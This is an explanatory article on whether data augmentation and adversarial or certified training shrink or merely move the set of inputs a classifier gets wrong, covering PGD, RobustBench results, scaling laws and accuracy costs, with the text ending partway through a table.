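# Data augmentation and robust training: do they shrink the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong?

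## What a failure region is and what it means for it to shrink

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a message to a chatbot, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "harmful". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values (parameters) rather than on hand-written rules. Developers train a network on a training set, which pairs many example inputs with their correct labels, by adjusting the parameters until the network's answers match the labels as often as they can manage. They then check the network on a test set of labelled inputs not used in training.

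Both collections are samples from an input distribution, which gives each possible input its probability of occurring. A photo app, for example, receives many pictures of dogs and very few of pangolins. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the distribution of inputs a program receives in actual use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that ordinary test accuracy estimates reliability only if the test set is statistically representative of that profile.

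Data augmentation and robust training are two common ways to reduce a classifier's mistakes. Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of the examples, and robust training targets the worst case within a stated set of alterations or groups. Either can lower the measured error rate, but the classifier may then fail on fewer inputs or just on different ones. To tell which, we first need to define the failure region that is supposed to shrink.

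### The region and three ways to measure it

The failure region of a classifier is the set of all inputs on which it gives the wrong answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call it the error set, E. The term "failure region" comes from software testing, where *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses it for a cluster of inputs that all make a program fail. Such a cluster has a size and a shape, which may be a block, a strip, or isolated points. A neural network may have a great many such clusters, and E here means all of them together.

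Nobody can list every input in E. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 7,000 digits. Most of those pictures look like random noise and have no correct label. Ford and colleagues therefore consider only perturbed versions of training or test images, and assume that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. Researchers measure E indirectly, in three main ways.

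- **Error rate under the normal distribution**, $P_{x \sim p}[x \in E]$. Here p is the distribution that the training data came from, and the quantity is the chance that a fresh input from p lands in E. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's probability of failure in the same form, so that each wrong answer counts in proportion to how often its input occurs in operation.
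- **Error rate under an altered distribution**, $P_{x \sim q}[x \in E]$. Here q might be the same images with random noise added, or with fog. Each choice of q gives a different number, and a classifier has no single "altered" error rate.
- **Distance to the nearest error**, $d(x, E)$. This is how far one would have to change a given input x before the classifier gets it wrong. Ford and colleagues report the share of inputs for which the distance exceeds some limit ε, while Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, use the average. Finding the exact distance is computationally intractable in general. Researchers run a search and take the nearest error it turns up, which can make a classifier look safer than it is.

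A classifier can do well by one of these and badly by another. Ford and colleagues work through the simplest case, a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Take a correctly classified image, add random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and suppose that the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. Then the nearest error lies at distance

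$$d(x, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 5.54 away from the original. So 99 of 100 random steps of length 5.54 do no harm, and one well-aimed step of 0.23 does. The reason is that only movement towards the plane matters, and in 3,072 dimensions a random step goes almost entirely sideways.

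Training can also improve some measures while worsening others. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one, which is trained on the worst small alteration of each example that a search can find. The adversarially trained classifier's nearest errors were further away on average, and it tolerated more noise. But those two measures missed a drop in accuracy on images with severely changed contrast, where it scored 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary classifier.

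Gilmer and colleagues found a starker case in an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They started a small network from parameters at which it made no errors and trained it further. The average loss (the penalty that training is meant to minimise) kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors. These errors were extremely improbable, and a lower average loss does not necessarily mean a lower error rate. Still, the network's failure region, empty at the start, grew while its average loss fell.

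### Shrinking, moving and the arithmetic of an update

When a new classifier replaces an old one, the failure region *shrinks* if the new model fixes at least one of the old model's errors and adds none, so that $E_{new} \subsetneq E_{old}$. It *moves* if the new model gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right. A region can move and also get smaller in probability, and much of the dispute about augmentation and robust training concerns this mixed case.

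The strict definition has a precedent in work on software updates. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update globally compatible if the new model is right on every input where the old model was right. They concede that this is hard to satisfy in practice and instead propose scoring an update by the fraction of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps.

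On any fixed set of inputs, a simple identity ties the two models together:

**new error = old error − fixed + broken**

"Fixed" is the share of inputs that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. "Broken" is the share that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and each such input is called a negative flip. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, derive the same relation in terms of accuracy and illustrate it with two updates of one toy model. Both updates produce the same net change in accuracy, but one breaks 1 input in 10 and the other breaks 3 in 10.

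Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs and errors fall from 500 to 400. The headline is a cut of one fifth. Here are three updates that would all produce it:

| | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the old model | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Fixed | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Broken | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors of the new model | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Old correct answers kept, of 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,300 | 9,100 |

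Under update A, the set of errors on this test set shrank. Under update B, half of the remaining errors are new, and under update C, all of them are. The two error totals determine only the difference between the number of inputs fixed and the number broken, so the number broken could be anything from 0 to 400. Finding the actual number requires running both models on the same inputs and comparing their results on each one.

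Even update A does not prove that the region shrank, because E extends far beyond any 10,000 inputs. One broken input is enough to show that a region moved, but finding none in a finite test, however large, doesn't rule out a move.

The three measures have a similar asymmetry. If the new region lies wholly inside the old one, its probability cannot be higher under any distribution, and its nearest error cannot be closer to any input. So if any of the measures gets worse, some errors must be new. In the contrast result, for example, the error rate rose from 14.3% to 44.7%, so by the identity the adversarially trained model must newly misclassify at least 30 in every 100 images. This shows that the region moved, without an input-by-input comparison. But the region can also move when every measure taken improves.

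There is no particular reason to expect a failure region to shrink by default. Ordinary training lowers the average number of mistakes but, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes, does not constrain what happens to particular inputs. Errors can move even when nobody has tried to improve the model. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, describe two copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting points, that were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, find that language model updates also turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

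The difference between updates A and C usually matters to people who work with a classifier, because they have learned where it fails, though it may not matter to someone who cares only about the total. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose system predicts which patients will come back to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then ships a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing about these new errors.

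They also tested the idea on paid volunteers, who sorted objects with the help of an AI adviser over 150 rounds. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Halfway through, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, the teams did worse than teams whose adviser stayed at 80%, because people had to relearn where it failed. When the update added no new errors, the teams did better. The task was artificial and the adviser's errors followed a simple rule, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital, though the same mechanism plausibly applies there.

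### Three things "rare" can mean

The inputs that matter most in this subject are often described as rare, and people use the word for three different situations.

An input may be **improbable in use**. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car's radar detected her about six seconds before impact, and that for the next five seconds the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object. The software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so the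 failure was partly due to a design decision rather than training. Campbell's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (2026) and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describe more recent, less serious examples.

An input may also belong to **a group with few training examples**. Malware comes in families, groups of related malicious programs, and Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of families dominate Android malware for years at a time. A detector trained on whatever is circulating will get many samples of those families and only a handful from each of the others. It may then do badly on the others with little effect on its overall error rate.

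Finally, an input may lie **outside the training distribution**, such as malware from a family that first appeared after the training set was collected. Ghiani and colleagues describe such families as introducing completely new patterns, which the detector has had no chance to learn.

An input can be rare in use without being absent from training, and the reverse is also possible. The new malware family might infect half the phones in a country within a month, which would make it common in use but still absent from training. Smoke on a road is uncommon, but a developer could collect any amount of footage of it. A larger sample from the same source will eventually include an input that is merely improbable, but not one that the source never produces. In the second case, getting the input right depends on how the classifier generalizes from what it has learned. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022),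 in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, make much the same distinction between failures that come from a shift in the data or an adversary and failures that go undetected because they are so improbable.

Classifiers do seem to make more errors on inputs that are rare in some sense. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) fitted a statistical model to the internal features that networks compute from CIFAR images, and found that the features of misclassified test images tended to have low probability under that model. But classifiers also get ordinary inputs wrong.

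### When one error costs more than the rest together

An error rate counts every mistake as one. If mistakes differ in cost, the quantity of interest is closer to

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_{x \in E} p(x)\,c(x)$$

where p(x) is the probability of an input and c(x) is the cost of getting it wrong. Go back to the 10,000 inputs and suppose that each of the 500 old errors cost a dollar. If 399 of the 400 new errors cost a dollar and the last one costs a thousand, the total has risen from $500 to $1,399 while the error rate fell by a fifth. An update that only fixes errors cannot do this. An update that moves them can, and the error rate gives no warning.

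Ziegler and colleagues go further and treat some failures as outside any such trade-off. In what they call a high-stakes setting, where one failure could be catastrophic, they still require good average performance, but avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment is a separate goal.

Filters that screen requests to AI systems are a current example. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes one such filter, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests. At that setting, its false negative rate (the share of harmful requests that it passes as harmless) is 21.4% overall but 38.9% for requests about chemical weapons, where a miss could be among the most harmful. Developers have started to hold back products over misses like these. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,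 as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models.

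## How augmentation and robust training work, and how far they cut the errors they target

Data augmentation and robust training usually leave the network's design unchanged. They change the objective that training minimizes, and therefore which mistakes it penalizes.

### Three training objectives

For a classifier that quantity is usually the cross-entropy loss, written L. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

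$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its label, and $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ.

Augmentation swaps each example for randomly altered copies that keep the example's label. If T is a distribution over alterations, such as small random shifts, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

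The training program approximates the inner average by drawing a new random alteration each time it uses an example. Over many passes, this has nearly the same effect as computing the average exactly.

Adversarial training uses the worst altered copy instead of the average one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

S is the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10, it usually lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$. Other kinds of robust training take the maximum over something else, such as labelled groups of examples.

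The difference between average and maximum loss matters most when harmful alterations are rare. Suppose 999 of 1,000 alterations of an image have a loss of 0.1 and the last has a loss of 5. The average is about 0.105, so augmentation has almost nothing to correct. Adversarial training works on the one alteration with the maximum loss of 5.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered inputs when training examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they added examples, the benefit faded, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. They discuss a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of augmentation, since it always picks the most confusing copy, but that view doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

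All three objectives are sums over training examples, which limits how much they can help with rare inputs. An example that appears once among 50,000 has one fifty-thousandth of the weight, and a kind of input that never appears has no term in the sum. Taking the maximum doesn't change this, because the search covers only images within 8 steps of a training image, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object is farther than that from every training image.

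### What each augmentation assumes about the label

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) defines an augmentation as a random function that turns the training sample into new labeled examples. The main condition is that any region of inputs with positive probability before augmentation must still have positive probability afterwards, so augmentation may add kinds of input but not remove them. The definition doesn't require the new labels to be correct. The reason for expecting correct labels differs by method, and each reason has exceptions.

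Crops and flips rely on a picture still showing the same thing after it is trimmed or mirrored. This is nearly always true for a photograph of a horse, but it is false for text, where a mirrored "b" is a "d", and for some medical images, where the diagnosis can depend on which side of the body the heart is on. A crop can also cut the labelled object out of the picture.

Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each pixel value in an image. This assumes the noise is too weak to hide whatever the label depends on. Noise that leaves a large dog recognisable may hide a hairline fracture or a distant pedestrian.

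Noise and adversarial training both rely on a more general assumption, that the correct label stays constant within some fixed distance of every example. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, examine when this is reasonable. In one of their examples, two points with opposite labels lie 0.2 apart, and another such pair lies 1.1 apart. A single radius has to be 0.1 or less to suit the first pair, although the second would allow 0.55. They also prove that, for some distributions, a radius only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one give different labels to half of all inputs, weighted by probability.

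Their remedy is to give each example its own radius, at most half the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. This ties the assumption to the data, but it probably works worst for groups with few training examples, because the nearest differently labelled neighbour may be missing from the sample, making the radius too large.

Methods that mix images rely on a stranger assumption. Mixup blends two pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture might be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. Such pictures rarely occur in the world. Blending the labels this way in effect assumes that the network's output should change in a straight line between two examples, which is wrong if a third class lies between them, as when a blend of two handwritten digits looks like a different digit. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and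 splits the label by area. If the rectangle contains only the grass around a dog, the picture is still labelled part dog. Cutout blanks out a patch and keeps the label, which is wrong when the patch covers the object.

Finally, developers can train a generative model to produce new images for a requested label. This assumes that the generator has learned what the label means, and any generated "deer" that looks like a horse enters the training set with the wrong label. The method is also limited for rare inputs, because in the recipe that now dominates work on CIFAR-10, the generator learns from the same training images as the classifier. It can produce variations on those images, but it has no information about objects that were never in them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also cite earlier evidence that generated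 images are easier to classify than real ones, which suggests that hard cases are underrepresented among generated images.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* compares augmentation methods by training the same network on CIFAR-10 with one method at a time, raising the share of altered examples from none to all in steps of a tenth. Classical alterations (crops, flips, rotations and colour changes) cut the ordinary error rate the most, and the resulting networks were also among the most resistant to attack. Mixup cut the ordinary error rate by less and left the network with the highest error under attack. Images from a generative adversarial network made no significant difference to the ordinary error rate but gave the lowest error under attack. Choosing between Mixup and the generated images by ordinary test error alone would therefore have led to the more fragile classifier.

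### Adversarial training step by step

The maximum in the adversarial objective is impossible to compute by trying everything. If each of 3,072 numbers can move up to 8 steps either way, it has up to 17 possible values, and the number of altered versions of a single picture has about 3,780 digits. Developers search instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search uses the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, write one step of it as

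$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \text{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size. One round of training goes like this:

1. **Random start.** Take a small batch of training images and add to each a random alteration from the allowed set S.
2. **Gradient step.** Move every number in the image by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all numbers move by the same amount.
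3. **Projection.** Bring any number that has gone past the limit back to the limit.
4. **Repetition.** Do steps 2 and 3 again, commonly ten times in all with α = 2/255.
5. **Weight update.** Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, still using the original labels.

A pixel value of 100, for example, may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. Ten steps are enough to reach either end of the range from any starting point. After the weight update, the search has to begin again for the next batch because the changed network has different weak spots.

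Most of the computation goes into the search. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a round with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives a factor of ten. It also describes a newer practice that requires less computation, in which developers take a network already trained on a large dataset and adapt it adversarially to their own task (fine-tuning).

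Many variants keep some weight on the unaltered images. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, put several of them into one formula, in which the loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,\big(L_{\text{attacked}} - L_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary training, with β = 1 it is adversarial training as described above, and with β = ½ it is the average of the two. TRADES, a popular method, replaces the bracket with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the original and the altered image. This term penalizes only disagreement between the two predictions, so the first term is needed to make them correct. Across the six image datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, TRADES did better overall than the plain version.

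PGD finds a harmful alteration, but not necessarily the worst one, and training with too weak a search can leave the network with no robustness. The version that needs the least computation takes one large step instead of ten small ones. Training can then settle on parameters for which that single step finds nothing harmful, although a longer search does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with the one-step search against changes of 12/255 scored 80.23% on unaltered images but 0.00% under a strong attack of the same size. Its accuracy on unaltered images gave no sign of the failure. The paper's own modified one-step method scored 32.13% under the attack, so training with a single step can still give some robustness.

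### Why robust training gives up weak evidence

A small linear classifier shows how the maximum changes the evidence that a network relies on. The classifier multiplies each of eleven features by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. On a certain "yes" input, the first feature has weight 1 and value 1. The other ten each have weight 0.5 and value 0.2. The score is

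$$1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2$$

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.3. The worst attack lowers all eleven at once and removes

$$0.3 \times (1 + 10 \times 0.5) = 1.8$$

The score drops to 0.2, so the answer is still right, but only by a small margin. A classifier that ignores the ten weak features starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.3, which leaves 0.7.

Each weak feature adds 0.1 to the score, but an attacker can subtract 0.15 by changing it. A feature whose value is smaller than the allowed change lowers the worst-case score, even if it is useful on average, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero.

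The reduced classifier also gets some inputs wrong that the full classifier gets right. Suppose another "yes" input has a misleading first feature, with the value −1, while the ten weak features are at 0.3. The full classifier correctly gives it a score of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, but the reduced classifier gives it −1 and gets it wrong. This input is a negative flip, and the failure region has moved even though the reduced classifier resists attacks better.

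Tsipras and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a whole distribution of inputs. Their data have one strong feature that agrees with the correct label on, say, 95% of inputs, and many weak features that together almost always indicate the correct label. A standard linear method (a support vector machine) that minimises the ordinary loss gets more than 99% of unaltered inputs right, but less than 1% under attack. When the same method minimises the adversarial loss, it relies on the strong feature and gets 95% right with or without an attack. Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from above 99% to 95%, so at least 4 inputs in 100 must be ones that the first classifier got right and the second gets wrong.

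More data would not help here, because the conflict is in the distribution. How far this carries over to photographs is debatable. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task is built so that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, whereas people seem to be both on many real tasks. They reply that a network may still rely on fragile features when it doesn't have to, and will then lose accuracy once robust training stops it from using them.

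### What a guarantee covers

Unlike a search, certified methods can prove that no alteration in a given perturbation set changes the answer on a given input.

Certified training uses limits that hold for every input in the perturbation set, instead of individual examples. Layer by layer, the program computes the lowest and highest possible value of every number inside the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no alteration in the set can change the answer. Training then lowers a loss based on these limits. The limits tend to be loose, and a network that keeps them tight is usually much less accurate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists one such network from 2020 as right on 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and provably right on 32.24% under any change of up to 8/255. Under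 the leaderboard's attacks, it is right on 32.64%. Its true accuracy under such changes must lie between the last two figures, so it is known to within half a percentage point. Most networks on the leaderboard have no useful lower limit on this accuracy.

Randomized smoothing puts the guarantee in a vote. The program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, the outcome of the vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

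$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is the same expression as the distance to the nearest error of a linear classifier, with p in place of 1 − μ. A flat boundary turns out to be the worst case, which is why the formula holds for any network. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is again about 0.23. Because p comes from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

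Both guarantees mean that the answer stays the same near one input, even if that answer is wrong. They cover only the stated set of changes, so a proof about small changes in pixel values doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar object. They also rely on the assumption that the correct label is constant throughout the set. For smoothing, the guarantee applies to the vote, not the underlying network, and every classification requires many runs. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often need a lot of computation to run, or do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained networks. This helps explain why most work on the benchmark doesn't use them.

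### Progress on CIFAR-10

The usual measure of progress is robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error. RobustBench estimates it with AutoAttack, which *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. White-box attacks use the network's parameters, and black-box attacks see only its outputs. These figures from RobustBench are all for changes of up to 8/255:

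| CIFAR-10 classifier | Added training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2019 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

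Madry and colleagues built the 2017 model and made the PGD search the standard way to train robust networks. Under attack, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, while the ordinary classifier's fell to zero. Since then, the robust error (the error rate under attack) has dropped from about 56% to about 26%.

The 2024 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, was still at the top of the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. There has been less progress on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test classifiers on it with changes half as large. The strongest of four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*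 (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images, and 79.7% without an attack.

These accuracies under attack are upper limits, and better attacks have repeatedly lowered such figures. MeanSparse, a modification of the 2024 model, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but an attack designed for it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. An attack designed for another RobustBench entry lowered its accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. But plain adversarially trained networks have mostly kept their scores, so the gain of nearly 30 points since 2017 is very likely real.

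### Robust overfitting and the value of more images

One obstacle was robust overfitting. Ordinary training can often continue for a long time without harm, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set typically peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a typical case. Robust test accuracy jumped after the first scheduled reduction in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), at the hundredth pass through the data, and dropped in the passes that followed. Accuracy on unaltered test images keeps improving throughout, as Rebuffi and colleagues note, so the ordinary error rate doesn't reveal the problem.

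Stopping training early limits the damage from robust overfitting. In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, the overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10. This fits theoretical results showing that robust learning can require more data than standard learning.

Three earlier groups had found no gain from adding augmentation to adversarial training, though it is the obvious substitute when no more images are available. Rebuffi and colleagues did find a gain when they combined it with weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the parameters from successive training steps. Using CutMix as the augmentation, they reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous best.

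They found that snapshots of a network from different points in the same training run had the same total accuracy but differed in their individual predictions, much like the two separately trained copies that Yan and colleagues compared. They argue that averaging the snapshots combines their strengths. CutMix helped more than Cutout, apparently because it kept the snapshots equally accurate while their predictions still differed.

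Generated images then brought the largest gains. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 55.27% with no generated images and 70.69% with 50 million under the best plain recipe, though part of that difference comes from a larger network and longer training. With the same network, going from 1 million to 20 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 63.96% to 67.31% and accuracy on unaltered images from 91.43% to 92.44%, though training also took three times as many passes.

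Huang and colleagues also rewarded the classifier during adversarial training for developing internal features similar to those inside a diffusion model, the type of generator that had made the images. Their best CIFAR-10 network was 72.03% accurate under attack and 95.13% accurate without one. It was less robust than the network that set the 2024 record but more accurate on unaltered images, and it used one sixth as many generated images. On ImageNet, adding the same reward raised robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% for one network and from 54.88% to 55.53% for another.

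### Scaling laws and the human ceiling

If more images and larger networks help, one would like to know how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network, N, and the number of images, D:

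$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E_0$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E_0$ is a floor that remains however large they get. Both $B$ and $E_0$ depend on the quality of the generated images. For good images, the law implies that developers should enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. Following this advice produced a network that was less than a third the size of the previous record holder and almost a percentage point more robust, with the same training compute. It also led to the 73.71% record.

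The same law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as existing methods are scaled up, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the paper equates to some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The record model took a little over $10^{21}$, nearly a billion times fewer. This extrapolation depends heavily on the formula, and the law was fitted only to one family of networks, WideResNets. A better architecture or training method would change the curve.

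The 90% level is close to an estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. The record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify those 2,629 and averaged about 64%. If they would have been right on every image the model got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the assumption about the other images favors them. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

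People failed mainly because some of the pictures no longer showed what the label said. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, using answers from people and from GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the change led the network and most people to choose the same wrong class, for example by making a horse look like another animal.

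For those 727 images, about 7% of the test set, the original label is no longer correct. A classifier that disagrees with it isn't making a mistake, so the images don't belong in its failure region. Excluding these invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used during training produce invalid images, in which case adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a wrong answer.

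There is less evidence on scaling for text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines spam filters built from Pythia, a family of open language models in different sizes. The attack, GCG, searches for text strings that make the filter fail, and the experiment measures how much computation adversarial training needs to bring the attack's success rate below 10%. The computation needed grew more slowly than model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66 depending on which model size the fit left out. A model ten times larger would thus need roughly four times as much computation for adversarial training, while its original training takes ten times as much. But the result depended on the attack used in training, and no model reached the target after training against a weaker attack that tries random text.

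### The cost on unaltered images

Papers on robust training usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not how accurate a similar network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports this missing figure for 184 of the 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

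These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. About half of the networks had no exact counterpart, so Bunzel compared them with networks of a related design, and the ordinary networks came from other people's training runs. With exact counterparts only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points, but the CIFAR-10 gap grows slightly, to 7.92. The pattern is too consistent to be explained by poor matching alone.

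The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over the years, and the best robust networks now lose less than the average, but the loss is still considerable. The most accurate ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data gets 0.5% of unaltered test images wrong, and the 2024 record model gets 6.32% wrong. Replacing the first with the second would give a classifier that withstands AutoAttack on about 74 images in every 100, but it would also get wrong at least 5.8 unaltered images in every 100 that the old classifier got right.

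## Proofs, and experiments where every correct answer is known

A test set covers only a tiny part of a failure region, and after an attack it can be unclear whether an image still matches its label. Artificial tasks avoid both problems because a formula gives the correct answer for every input. On these tasks, researchers can prove how the size of a failure region limits its distance from ordinary inputs, and search for errors without worrying about wrong labels. They can also prove that training on altered copies of training examples sometimes makes a classifier worse. How well these results apply to photographs depends on the assumptions.

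### Rare errors can still be close

The failure region of a linear classifier is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The formula that Ford and colleagues use for this case, the half-space relation, links the distance d from an image to its nearest error with the error rate μ in noise of standard deviation σ:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1, it gives these distances:

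| Error rate in noise, μ | Distance to the nearest error, d |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 0.23 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 0.60 |

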